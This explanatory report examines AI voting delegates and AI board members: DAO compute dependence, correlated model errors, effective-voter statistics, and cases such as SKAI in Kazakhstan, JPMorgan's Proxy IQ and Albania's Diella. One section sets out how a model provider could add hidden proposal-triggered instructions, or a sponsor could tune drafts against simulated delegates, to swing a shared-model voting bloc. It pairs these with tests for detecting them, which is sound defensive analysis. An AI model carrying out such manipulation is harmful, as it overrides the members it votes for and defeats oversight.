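Replacing a provider is fairly easy for simple work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude Fable 5.2 through their clouds, so a delegate that uses the model may be able to keep working if one of them refuses service. If Anthropic refuses, the delegate might stop working unless its operator has a second model ready. One cloud provider's refusal could also affect several competing models, since Marciniak points out that they may depend on the same provider. An assessor should ask which model and which cloud each delegate uses, and whether its operator has tested a replacement for both.

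Cloud companies also have reasons not to abuse their position. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A supplier that cut off such a customer would lose a great deal of money. A small DAO doesn't have this protection, because its business is worth almost nothing to the supplier.

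### Votes in return for contributions

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work, connects compute to votes through its token. The network is divided into subnets, each for one kind of work. Miners do the work on their own or rented machines, and validators score it. The scores determine the miners' pay. Each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, which includes tokens that other holders have delegated to it.

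The scoring rule gives most of the power to validators who hold a majority of the stake. It caps each miner's scores at the highest level that validators with at least half of the stake support, then averages them, weighted by stake. Suppose validators with 45% of the stake score a miner at 0.9 and the others score it at 0.1. The rule cuts the 0.9 to 0.1, so the miner gets 0.1. If the first group held 55% of the stake instead, its 0.9 would stand and the miner would get 0.54 for the same work.

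This protects the network from a small group that overrates its friends, but not from a group with most of the stake. Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun analysed 64 subnets in 2025 and found considerable concentration in both stake and rewards, with rewards depending far more on stake than on the quality of the work. Compute alone doesn't earn votes in Bittensor, because a miner has to earn tokens and stake them. An investor can buy the same influence without running a machine. Holders can move their delegated stake away from a validator they distrust, which gives them some protection if they pay attention.

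Bittensor's direct influence on the AI industry is still small. Allen and colleagues write that decentralised governance has no real adoption yet in mainstream AI, and that decentralised AI projects still need rigorous cost comparisons with centralised ones.

Governments have also tied votes to contributions. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave members votes on its board in proportion to their investment. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, held the American share, which began at about 61%. From 1973, a permanent agreement based each member's investment on its use of the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries used them more.

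Intelsat's permanent agreement also limited the largest investor's power. No board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members regardless of their investment. A member with 40% of the votes could therefore prevent a two-thirds majority, but could block a proposal only if at least three other members also opposed it. Intelsat also had an assembly in which each state had one vote.

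William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought have proposed Intelsat as a model for the international governance of advanced AI. The model appeals because it lets a leading country keep a large say while giving others some influence and a share of the benefits. A country that would refuse to join an institution that gave each state one vote might accept those terms.

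Copying Intelsat's rule would require deciding what counts as a contribution. If votes followed the location of new compute, the United States would start with 72%, and only a cap like Intelsat's would prevent it from deciding everything alone. Shares of compute can also change quickly. If two members each contribute half and one doubles its contribution, the other's share falls to a third. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of new capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so members who could not keep buying would soon lose influence. Under Intelsat, which tied shares to use, the leader's share instead fell as other members caught up.

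### Whether capacity is spreading

There is good evidence that more people can now get capable AI. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. The number of developers offering the highest-quality model at its price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model typically held that position for only a few months. The OECD also credits open-source development with lowering the cost of entry and reducing dependence on a few providers.

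Anyone may download the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and use it commercially, so DeepSeek cannot switch off a copy that runs on someone else's machine. But the model has 552 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and at one byte each they would fill the memory of about seven 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Most members of a DAO would have to rent a machine that large, probably from a cloud company. An open model would therefore give them more suppliers to choose from, but they would still depend on one.

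Computation is also getting cheaper. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. For simple work, this growth makes members more equal. Once everyone can afford an agent that reads every proposal, a rival with a thousand times more compute gains little from reading them again. But in a contest such as persuasion or negotiation, a side's advantage depends on how much compute it has relative to the other, so if both sides' capacity grows by a factor of 4.6, the richer side is still ahead by the same ratio.

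Public compute could narrow that ratio. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe, which pool publicly funded computing capacity for broad access. It also cites BigScience, a collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputer time. Such projects show that a group can build a model without owning a data centre, although the paper counts the shortage of compute among the main constraints on collective control of AI.

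A public pool of compute also needs someone to decide who may use it. Garrido-Merchán draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In the arrangements that lasted, the people affected by the rules could usually help change them, and those who monitored the resource answered to its users. If a few officials or large laboratories allocate public compute without such checks, they gain the same power to refuse service as a cloud company.

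## When many people's AI delegates run on the same model

Once an agent can read a proposal for less than a cent, every member of a DAO can afford one. *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin proposes AI ‘stewards’ to help reinvent DAO governance* (2026) describes Buterin's February 2026 proposal for personal AI "stewards" that would vote privately on members' behalf. Each steward would learn its user's values and refer important questions to the user.

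The plan would give busy members an alternative to abstaining or delegating, both of which add to the influence of a few people. A steward would vote according to its member's views. In the example fund, the three largest voters would lose their joint majority once members cast 11 million votes, only a million more than usual. Private voting would also guard against the almost free bribe that Dal Bó describes. But the plan disperses power only if stewards vote differently when their members disagree.

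### Plans, products and live agents

Most of this work is still at the planning stage. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data up to September 2026, found 979 tokens linked to AI agent projects but judged that agents in governance "remain largely a blueprint". In *Stanford OpenLab x House of Stake*, NEAR House of Stake announces research for the NEAR blockchain on AI agents that could reduce voter fatigue under human oversight. The partners still have to build prototypes and put them to the community. An agent that votes as its owner would is a kind of digital twin, a model that uses data about a person to predict what that person would say or do.

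DeGov, which makes governance software, advertises one AI agent for each DAO on its platform rather than a personal steward for each member. Any member can delegate to the agent, and it always comes first in the list of delegates. Members who pick the first name would soon give it many votes. *Toward Web 4.0* warns that a single capable agent could collect votes from many users, including votes that other delegates pass on. It also cites experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and did worse than groups in which everyone voted.

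Arbitrum provides a well-documented live case. In September 2024, its DAO lent the voting power of 7 million treasury tokens to Event Horizon, a project meant to share it among small holders. Event Horizon's *The mission* reports that only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months. The project then let people set up an AI agent by answering a few questions in under two minutes, and the number of users rose from 10 to 150 in two weeks. Each user directed about 43,000 of the borrowed votes, equal to tokens worth about $21,500, which gave people a reason to create fake users. Event Horizon acknowledges a Sybil attack, which it blames on a weak identity check. It later offered to abstain whenever its votes were likely to decide a contested result.

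L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* objected that members had never approved the switch to AI, although the pool was now Arbitrum's 19th biggest delegate. Event Horizon supported the proposal, and the DAO voted to cut the loan from 7 million tokens to 100,000, according to a later post in the proposal's forum thread. One delegate had argued for keeping the full loan because the DAO would struggle more to reach its quorum without it. A pool of AI votes can therefore become hard to remove even when few people are enthusiastic about it.

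The episode is good evidence that people will use an agent that takes two minutes to set up, but poor evidence that the agents voted as their owners wanted. Event Horizon asks whether 10 people voting by hand are better than 10,000 agents with 90% accuracy, but gives no measurement to support the 90% figure. The result also depends on which side's agents make the errors. Suppose the owners of 10,000 agents oppose a proposal by 5,400 to 4,600. The proposal still fails if the 1,000 wrong votes come equally from both sides, but it passes by 5,600 to 4,400 if they all come from opponents' agents.

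### An AI voter and 3,383 past decisions

A larger body of evidence comes from votes that had already taken place. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, tested an AI voter on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. The voter ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and worked like this:

1. Software tools fetched the proposal, its options and the votes so far.
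2. Other tools rated the mood of the forum discussion, tracked how the voting had moved, and collected data on token prices and deposits.
3. The model chose the option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth. Its instructions told it to treat the tally as only one piece of information.
4. It wrote a justification for its choice.

Capponi and colleagues compared each of the agent's choices with the actual result. They also calculated what share of the voting power, and what share of the individual voters, had made the same choice.

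| Proposals | Agent matched the result | Voting power that agreed with the agent | Voters who agreed with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,383 | 92.5% | 91% | 91% |
| 156 contested ones | 54.2% | 45.3% | 66.8% |

The average human voter chose the winning option 76.6% of the time, so Capponi and colleagues consider the agent a viable substitute for an average voter. But most results were easy to predict, because in at least half of the votes the winning option had about 99% of the voting power. In the 118 contested two-option votes, where the winner had 60% or less, the agent matched the result 58.1% of the time. The margin of error is about nine points, so this rate is hard to distinguish from chance.

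The agent still matched 91.7% of results when it had no information about the votes cast or the discussion, so it was not simply copying the tally, though its model may have seen some of these old decisions in training. There is little sign that it chose better than people did. Token prices rose after roughly half of the decisions it endorsed, and after a similar share of those the DAOs adopted.

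A high rate of agreement with past results is also a doubtful goal for a delegate, because under token-weighted voting the result is often what the largest holders wanted. Suppose the example fund's three largest voters approve a proposal that all 3,000 small holders oppose. A small holder's delegate that backs the proposal matches the result but votes against its owner's wishes. A company that rewarded its delegates for matching past results would train them to predict how large holders will vote and to cast small holders' votes the same way.

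DAO-AI's agent had no such training. In contested votes it agreed with two thirds of the individual voters but less than half of the voting power, so Capponi and colleagues think it stays closer to ordinary voters than to coalitions of large holders. But the study used a single agent with a single aim, and did not test whether agents with different owners would disagree. A member who cared more about low fees than growth, for example, might have wanted a different vote.

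### Why delegates with different owners vote alike

Delegates can vote alike even if their owners have never met. They may run on the same model, start from the same default instructions or read the same summary of a proposal.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports this on a public platform where 159 AI agents debated on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and can then join debates without asking again. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions from agents that acted alone scored 0.745, while those from agents that had first interviewed their users about the topic scored 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions from agents acting alone began with "Technical safety governance is".

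Agents with longer user profiles wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Agents that users hosted themselves scored 0.747, even though they probably ran on a wider range of models. Low and colleagues infer that language models in general tend to converge on such topics. The comparison with interviewed users is less reliable because it rests on only 33 opinions, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views.

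Digital twins have a similar weakness. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built from detailed data about individuals predicted their answers with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for twins given only demographic information and 73.4% for a model given no information about the person. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. When an agent has no clear instruction on a question, it seems to give the model's usual answer. Members are least likely to have given instructions on obscure technical proposals, which are the ones they most want to delegate.

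Owners could correct this by checking how their agents voted. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys warn that if users never correct their agent, it ends up reflecting the company that built its model. They found that getting users to come back was at least as hard as representing them accurately. Event Horizon's agents also keep representing a user "until told otherwise".

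Using models from several companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. One Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. More accurate models were also more likely to make the same errors as each other, so delegates could become more alike as members switch to better models.

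Different models can make the same error consistently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both usually gave it consistently across repeated attempts. The sample is small, so chance could explain some of the overlap.

### The effective number of independent voters

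A standard formula from survey statistics converts such agreement into an equivalent number of independent voters. Let v be the variance of each vote, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n, because individual errors tend to cancel out in a large group. If the average correlation between two votes is r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match, less cancels out. Each of the n votes contributes v to the variance of the total, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes rv. Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average:

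v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The effective number of voters is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 delegates and a correlation of r = 0.6, the effective number of delegates is 1,000 / 600.4, or about 1.7. Adding a million more would make almost no difference, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent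 errors would have produced less than one such case. Human annotators were not fully independent either, with effective numbers from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions.

Two other experiments found even fewer effective voters. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek judged whether to buy or sell financial assets. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged which software packages involved cryptography. The correlation for the software packages in this table is calculated from the reported effective number of voters.

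| Experiment | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | about 0.5 | 1.6 |
| *Unanimously Bullish*, trading calls | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The trading result is relevant to Cybergov, a live AI delegate that votes on spending proposals for the blockchain Polkadot, using voting power that a foundation has delegated to it. In *Cybergov V0*, its developer explains that it combines the judgments of three language models because three independent models, each right more than half the time, will be right more often together than alone. If the three trading models' errors had been independent, their majority vote should have been 64.9% accurate. It was 59.9% accurate, about the same as one model alone. Models may disagree more about funding proposals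 than about markets, so Cybergov might still gain some accuracy from using three, but its developer would have to measure that.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the formula only for voters who are equally likely to be right and whose votes are equally correlated in every pair. A weighted version is needed when delegates' holdings differ widely. The correlation also has to be measured on questions like those the delegates will vote on, since models that give similar answers about trading may give different answers about a DAO's fees.

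Even when these conditions hold, the effective number describes how steady the average vote is, but it isn't enough to determine how often the majority will be right. In a case adapted from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), each of 1,000 delegates is right 60% of the time. On 60% of proposals they all copy one answer, and on the rest they decide independently. The correlation between their votes is 0.6, so the effective number is 1.7 voters. Yet the majority is right 76% of the time, because it is almost always right when the delegates decide independently.

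As with voting-bloc entropy, a low score can also reflect agreement for good reasons, which is not capture. The software experiment measured how answers varied, not errors, so five models that correctly recognised the same package counted as dependent. Kohli and *Unanimously Bullish* avoid this by correlating errors. A DAO rarely has right answers to compare with, but it could ask a sample of owners how they would have voted and correlate their delegates' departures from those answers.

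A voting rule can limit the damage from biased agents. *Generative AI voting* (2026) concludes that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to the biases and inconsistencies of language models. The fund has less of this protection because a bare majority of votes cast decides everything.

### What the shared model does to the fund

A low correlation between delegates' past votes does not rule out capture. If someone can change the model, delegates that have disagreed for a year might all vote together on the one proposal that matters. A cautious assessor should therefore also work out what happens if every delegate on one model votes the same way.

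In the fund, 2.6 million votes depend on one provider's model. Together with the largest voter's 2.5 million, they make up 5.1 million of the 10 million votes usually cast, so the Nakamoto coefficient falls from 3 to 2. The votes that depend on the model would be the fund's largest bloc, although the provider owns no tokens.

The bloc would also leave one of the three large voters without influence. If the other small holders split evenly, each side starts with 0.95 million votes. Among the bloc, the largest voter and the second-largest voter, any two that vote together then win. The third-largest voter's 1.2 million votes no longer affect any result, because even with the bloc's support, that voter loses to the two larger voters by 4.75 million votes to 5.25 million.

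Shifting only part of the bloc can be enough to decide a vote. Suppose the largest voter wants a proposal that the other two large voters oppose, and the small holders' votes split evenly, both on the shared model and off it. The proposal fails by 4.75 million votes to 5.25 million. It would pass if slightly more than 250,000 of the shared model's "no" votes, about one in five, changed to "yes". A modest tilt in the model's judgment could cause that shift while most delegates went on disagreeing with one another.

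The fund's figures are assumptions, and a DAO's ledger does not show each model's real share. A provider's share of the general AI market would be a poor substitute, because one popular delegate service may choose the model for thousands of members, who may not know which one it uses.

### Who could use such a bloc

A provider could train a new version of its model to favour certain proposals, or add hidden instructions that take effect when a request contains a DAO proposal. But the provider may not know what each owner has told their delegate, and a clear instruction to oppose all fee increases leaves little room for bias in the model to affect the vote. Changes to the model would also reach the provider's other customers, some of whom might notice. A company whose customers spend billions has little reason to risk a scandal over a $30 million treasury. A rogue employee might still take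 the risk, as might a provider with a direct interest in a much larger institution.

The operator of a delegate service can influence votes more easily because it writes the default instructions. Replacing "support long-term growth" with "support proposals that raise the token price" could change thousands of votes without altering the model.

A proposal's sponsor may not need cooperation from either company. The sponsor can test drafts on the same model, using a few typical member profiles, and keep rewriting until most of the simulated delegates approve. At the price of GPT-6 Luna, testing 1,000 drafts on one profile would cost about $3. Sponsors have always adapted proposals to their voters, and members benefit if the rewriting removes real faults. But it could also produce wording that gets the model's approval and would not persuade the members themselves. Such wording would sway only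 some of a varied group of human voters, but here it could sway 2.6 million votes at once.

An accidental shift is probably more common than any of these. A provider might update its model for unrelated reasons and make the delegates slightly more willing to approve grants. Nobody has captured the fund yet, but the first person to notice the change can exploit it.

### Tests that could reveal a shift

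An assessor could check for changes in a model by keeping a set of old proposals and member instructions and rerunning them after every update. If 5% of the votes change, in both directions, ordinary variation is a likely explanation. If nearly all the changed votes now favour grants, the delegates' operators should find out why before the next vote. Operators who use an open model can also keep the old version.

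An assessor could run the same instructions on another company's model to help separate one provider's influence from tendencies that models share. If the votes change, they depend partly on the choice of model and not only on the owners' instructions. If the votes stay the same, both models may still have the same bias, as the research on correlated errors suggests. To check for favouritism, the assessor could change only the name of the company that would receive the money and see whether the votes change.

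None of these tests shows what the owners want, so someone has to ask them. Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about the recent action most likely to misrepresent them. A DAO could ask a random sample of owners to vote before they see their delegates' choices. If those owners split evenly on a proposal that 80% of their delegates supported, the owners' views don't explain the delegates' agreement.

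Outsiders can run some of these checks only if they can see the votes. A fall in voting-bloc entropy after a model update would be a useful warning, but nobody could calculate it if stewards voted in secret, as Buterin proposes. Cybergov instead publishes its inputs and outputs, with digital fingerprints that reveal later changes. This lets anyone check what its models answered, including people offering bribes. To guard against both bribery and hidden blocs, a DAO could keep individual votes secret but publish the totals for each model.

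## Who controls an AI that holds a seat or casts an institution's votes

A member of the example fund can dismiss a delegate that votes badly, but few people can dismiss an AI system that sits on a board, serves as a minister or advises on thousands of shareholder votes. An assessor has to look at the people around such a system, because its operator may own shares and have a career to protect. The system itself has neither, so it can seem more neutral than a human member.

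| Question | What the person in control could do | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the system? | Pick one whose leanings suit them | The appointment decision and any tests of alternatives |
| Who writes its instructions? | Decide what counts as a good outcome | The full text, with a dated history of changes |
| Who supplies its information? | Leave out inconvenient facts | A list of sources and of the people who can edit them |
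| Who can overrule or replace it? | Cancel votes they dislike | The written procedure and a log of each use |
| Who sees its records? | Hide errors or favouritism | Inputs, outputs and votes, kept by someone independent of the operator |
| Who answers for its votes? | Avoid blame for a decision they wanted | The name of a person whom a court or the members could hold responsible |

If one office controls all of this, the seat in practice gives that office an extra vote. Anyone who wants to misuse the system needs others to help or ignore it when people with different interests share control.

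### SKAI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna is a state holding company that controls many of Kazakhstan's largest energy, mining and transport businesses. In *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, Smolina (2026) reports that the president traces its design to Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. But Singapore's government does not direct Temasek's individual investments, while Kazakhstan's prime minister chairs Samruk-Kazyna's board. Kazakhstan's government is also the fund's only shareholder, elects the board and appoints the chief executive.

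SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, received a seat on Samruk-Kazyna's board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. According to the news agency Fergana, a former economic aide to the president had just left the board, which freed a seat.

SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh-language model. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (Marabai, 2025) says Kazakhstan created the model with the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee. SKAI runs on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies. A foreign cloud company therefore cannot suspend it, although one could suspend the delegates in the example fund. But the supercomputer's owner is a company that the fund's board is supposed to oversee.

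Little is known about SKAI's instructions. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people would set SKAI's prompts and keep the wording a kind of corporate secret. The fund does not appear to have published any prompts since.

The fund uploaded all board documents from 2008 onward and says it trained SKAI on them. Official accounts don't make clear whether this training changed the model itself or only gave it an archive to search. Either way, the documents come from a board whose work the president wants to reform, and he alleges that corruption in the fund goes back to earlier managements. If SKAI learned to decide as this board did, it would repeat the board's habits, just as delegates trained to match past DAO results would repeat the choices of large holders.

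Current figures come from the companies that the board oversees. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* names four companies that supply production and financial data to the SKAI platform, including the national oil and gas company. The rest are due to join during 2026. A direct feed makes it harder for a manager to make the numbers look better before they reach the board, but it doesn't help if the company enters false ones.

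SKAI's first board meeting shows how hard such figures are to check from outside. SKAI presented data on the fund's purchases from domestic producers, which had risen by 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge. The official account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for the first nine months of 2025, and 414 contracts with 516 producers for the same months of 2024. The 2024 figures show fewer contracts than producers, so one of them is probably wrong. The mistake could be in the companies' data, SKAI's output or the press release.

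The account also doesn't mention purchases made without competition. In December 2026 President Tokayev said that 57% of these were deals between the fund's own companies (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). He saw a clear conflict of interest, because the fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and checks compliance. SKAI may have covered the subject at another meeting. But if its operators choose what it reports on, its reports can be accurate and still leave out the main problem.

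### SKAI's vote and its legal status

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI, an AI system, took part in six of the seven meetings held after it joined in 2025. A note attributes members' absences to "objective reasons" but does not explain why SKAI missed one. SKAI's votes do not appear to be public.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members after a change in April 2026: the prime minister, an assistant to the president, the chief executive, four independent directors and SKAI, which it does not count as independent. If the four independent directors opposed the other three people, they would win by 4 votes to 3 without SKAI, but SKAI could make it a tie by siding with the three. SKAI still adds little to the government's control, because the government also elects the independent directors and could choose others when their terms end. An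 owner's control of its own company is not capture in itself, but it would become capture if officials repeatedly used the fund for private ends against the interests of the public it is meant to benefit.

The seat may also be unlawful. Yersain Ospanov of the law firm Unicase examines the question in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). Kazakhstan's company law allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to be a director. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets the government elect its board. Ospanov answers that this law determines who elects the directors but does not change the rule on who may be one.

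He also points out that a director may not delegate the job, yet people have to load SKAI's documents, set up its participation and perhaps sign its ballots. The board held only 5 of its 21 meetings in 2025 in person and voted by absentee ballot in the rest, so at least two of the seven meetings after SKAI joined must have used absentee ballots. SKAI missed only one meeting, so it must have taken part in at least one absentee vote. Whoever submitted that ballot arguably did a director's work without being a director.

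Under the same law, a director who voted against a decision or missed the meeting can challenge it in court if the board broke the required procedure. A shareholder whose interests suffered can do the same, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Ospanov advises investors to obtain written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part. The fund could have avoided this problem by making SKAI an observer without a vote, and the board would still have received the same information. International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, gives this role to Aiden Insight, an AI system that follows board discussions and offers analysis.

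On 11 November 2026, anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. He had presented SKAI to the president the year before. Three weeks later Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency", criticised ineffective boards and ordered another reform. No public evidence links SKAI to the suspected offence, and the detention does not prove that SKAI missed anything, because SKAI may never have received the relevant documents. But most of the people who could influence the fund before SKAI was introduced were still there afterwards, and the detention weakens the official claim that SKAI's independence greatly reduces "the influence of human factors".

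SKAI's influence also extends beyond its vote. The board uses AI to prepare recommendations, so an error in the underlying data could affect the human directors' votes as well as SKAI's. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes more than 35 other AI agents for work such as procurement and finance. The fund plans to extend them to its companies from 2026, and within two years it wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions.

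### Proxy IQ and JPMorgan's shareholder votes

An asset manager that holds shares in thousands of companies on behalf of its clients usually votes at those companies' annual meetings. Few managers can study every item, so many buy research and recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset manager stopped using proxy advisers for its American votes and began using an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ.

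Law firms describe the platform's role differently. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that Proxy IQ analyses data for more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, the people who run the investments. Paul, Weiss writes that the asset manager will rely on AI tools to research companies and "make voting decisions". The two accounts are compatible if the platform recommends and a person approves. Who controls the votes then depends on how often that person disagrees. If portfolio managers accept 99 of every 100 recommendations without reading the research, Proxy IQ decides nearly all the votes even though people formally cast them. A log of recommendations and final votes would show how often managers disagree.

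Paul, Weiss puts the assets under management at about $4 trillion. This overstates the platform's voting power because it includes the asset manager's bonds, which carry no vote at annual meetings, and its foreign shares, which the change, limited to American companies, does not cover. To measure that power, an assessor would need the firm's share of the votes at each company.

When an asset manager stops following a shared adviser and uses its own system, influence over votes becomes less concentrated. Suppose ten asset managers each have 4% of a company's votes and six of them follow the same adviser. If the adviser changes its recommendation, 24% of the votes move. Once one manager leaves, the adviser moves 20% and the manager's own system moves 4%. Paul, Weiss expects customised voting policies to make results less predictable, particularly when shareholders fight over who should run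 a company. It also expects the advisers' support to matter less. Someone who wanted to sway many investors would then have to persuade more people.

An outside adviser, however, is separate from the bank that owns the asset manager. JPMorgan lends money and sells advice to many companies, and it could gain if its asset manager voted the way one of those companies wanted. There is no evidence that it has used Proxy IQ this way, and it could also have overruled an outside adviser. But an adviser's contrary recommendation would at least have left a record outside the bank. The advisers have also published their guidelines for companies and investors to read, although Glass Lewis plans to stop publishing its guidelines in 2027.

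The decision also had a political side, since it followed an order by President Trump against proxy advisers he considered politically motivated. A manager that writes its own policy can avoid an adviser's politics, but it must then face pressure from politicians and clients on its own.

The gain in diversity could also disappear. Braswell and colleagues expect more investors to develop their own AI models for voting. If many of these run on the same underlying model, their recommendations may be correlated, as those of many members' delegates can be. Investors would then again share an adviser without having chosen to. American mutual funds must publish their votes every year, so outsiders can check whether different managers' votes are becoming more alike.

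### Diella and the agency that built it

Albania's government introduced Diella as a chatbot in January 2025 and named it a minister later that year to fight corruption in public contracts. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

Prosecutors have since accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports charges against the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies. Prosecutors had not indicted any of them by August 2026. Prosecutors also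 suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reports that by November the inquiry also covered a former head of Albania's intelligence service.

These allegations concern people at the agency. The suspect tenders did not include the one for Diella's development, and nobody has shown that anyone captured a decision by Diella. Although Diella has the title of minister, it is not clear that it has made any decision that could be captured. Prime Minister Edi Rama says Diella will eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but the government has not fully explained how.

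The case still matters for those plans, because whoever sets an AI evaluator's scoring weights after seeing the bids can choose the winner, even if the model has no bias. Suppose two companies bid for a contract. Company A scores 90 for price and 60 for experience, and company B scores 70 and 95. If price counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 81 points to 77.5. If an official changes the instructions so that price and experience count equally, B wins by 82.5 to 75. The system scores both bids correctly each time, and the losing company sees only a consistent, impersonal result.

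### What the operator gains

The three cases show how much control over an AI system can stay with the institution that appointed it, though none documents an operator using one to win a particular decision. Kazakhstan's government chose SKAI, and the fund's own companies host it and supply its data. JPMorgan's asset manager owns Proxy IQ and casts the votes. Albania gave the job of developing an anti-corruption system to an agency whose leaders now face corruption charges.

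The operator may gain few or no votes from the system, but it can gain more from the belief that the system has no side. Directors are expected to question a minister's proposal, but they may seem to be ignoring the facts if they question an "independent" analysis. An official can also attribute a result they wanted to the system, which members cannot punish in any way that would matter to it. This advantage depends on trust, so it is weaker where people already suspect a publicity stunt, as several IT specialists told Fergana they did with SKAI.

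The same systems could make decisions easier to audit than human ones. An auditor who has an AI system's exact version, instructions and inputs can rerun a decision many times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human director's vote. For example, the auditor could give SKAI an old procurement file and check whether it flags a known conflict of interest. The test for favouritism among delegates, which changes only a company's name, would also work on tenders. A written justification is weaker evidence than these tests, because a language model can produce a plausible one for either result.

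Albania's government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. To keep that promise, it could publish the scoring weights before bids open, deposit the system's version and records with a body that AKSHI does not control, and let a losing bidder demand a rerun. These steps would expose an official who changed the weights late, but not one who wrote the original requirements to fit a single company, or companies that agreed their prices in advance. Prosecutors would still have to trace payments in those cases.

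## Control of the agenda and of what happens after the vote

A few people can capture an institution whose votes are spread among thousands, even if its Nakamoto coefficient is high, by controlling what happens before and after the vote. Before the vote, someone decides which proposals reach it, in what order and in what words. Whoever sets the scoring weights in a tender has a similar power, because they can choose the winner without changing any bid. After the vote, someone may have to carry out the result or have the power to stop it.

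### How the order of votes can choose the winner

Suppose a club has $1 million and three members with equal votes. Option A is to save the money, B is to spend it on grants and C is to pay it out to the members. They rank the options like this:

- Member 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Member 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Member 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Option A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the club votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can make any of the three win.

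| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | A against B | A |
| C against A | C | B against C | B |
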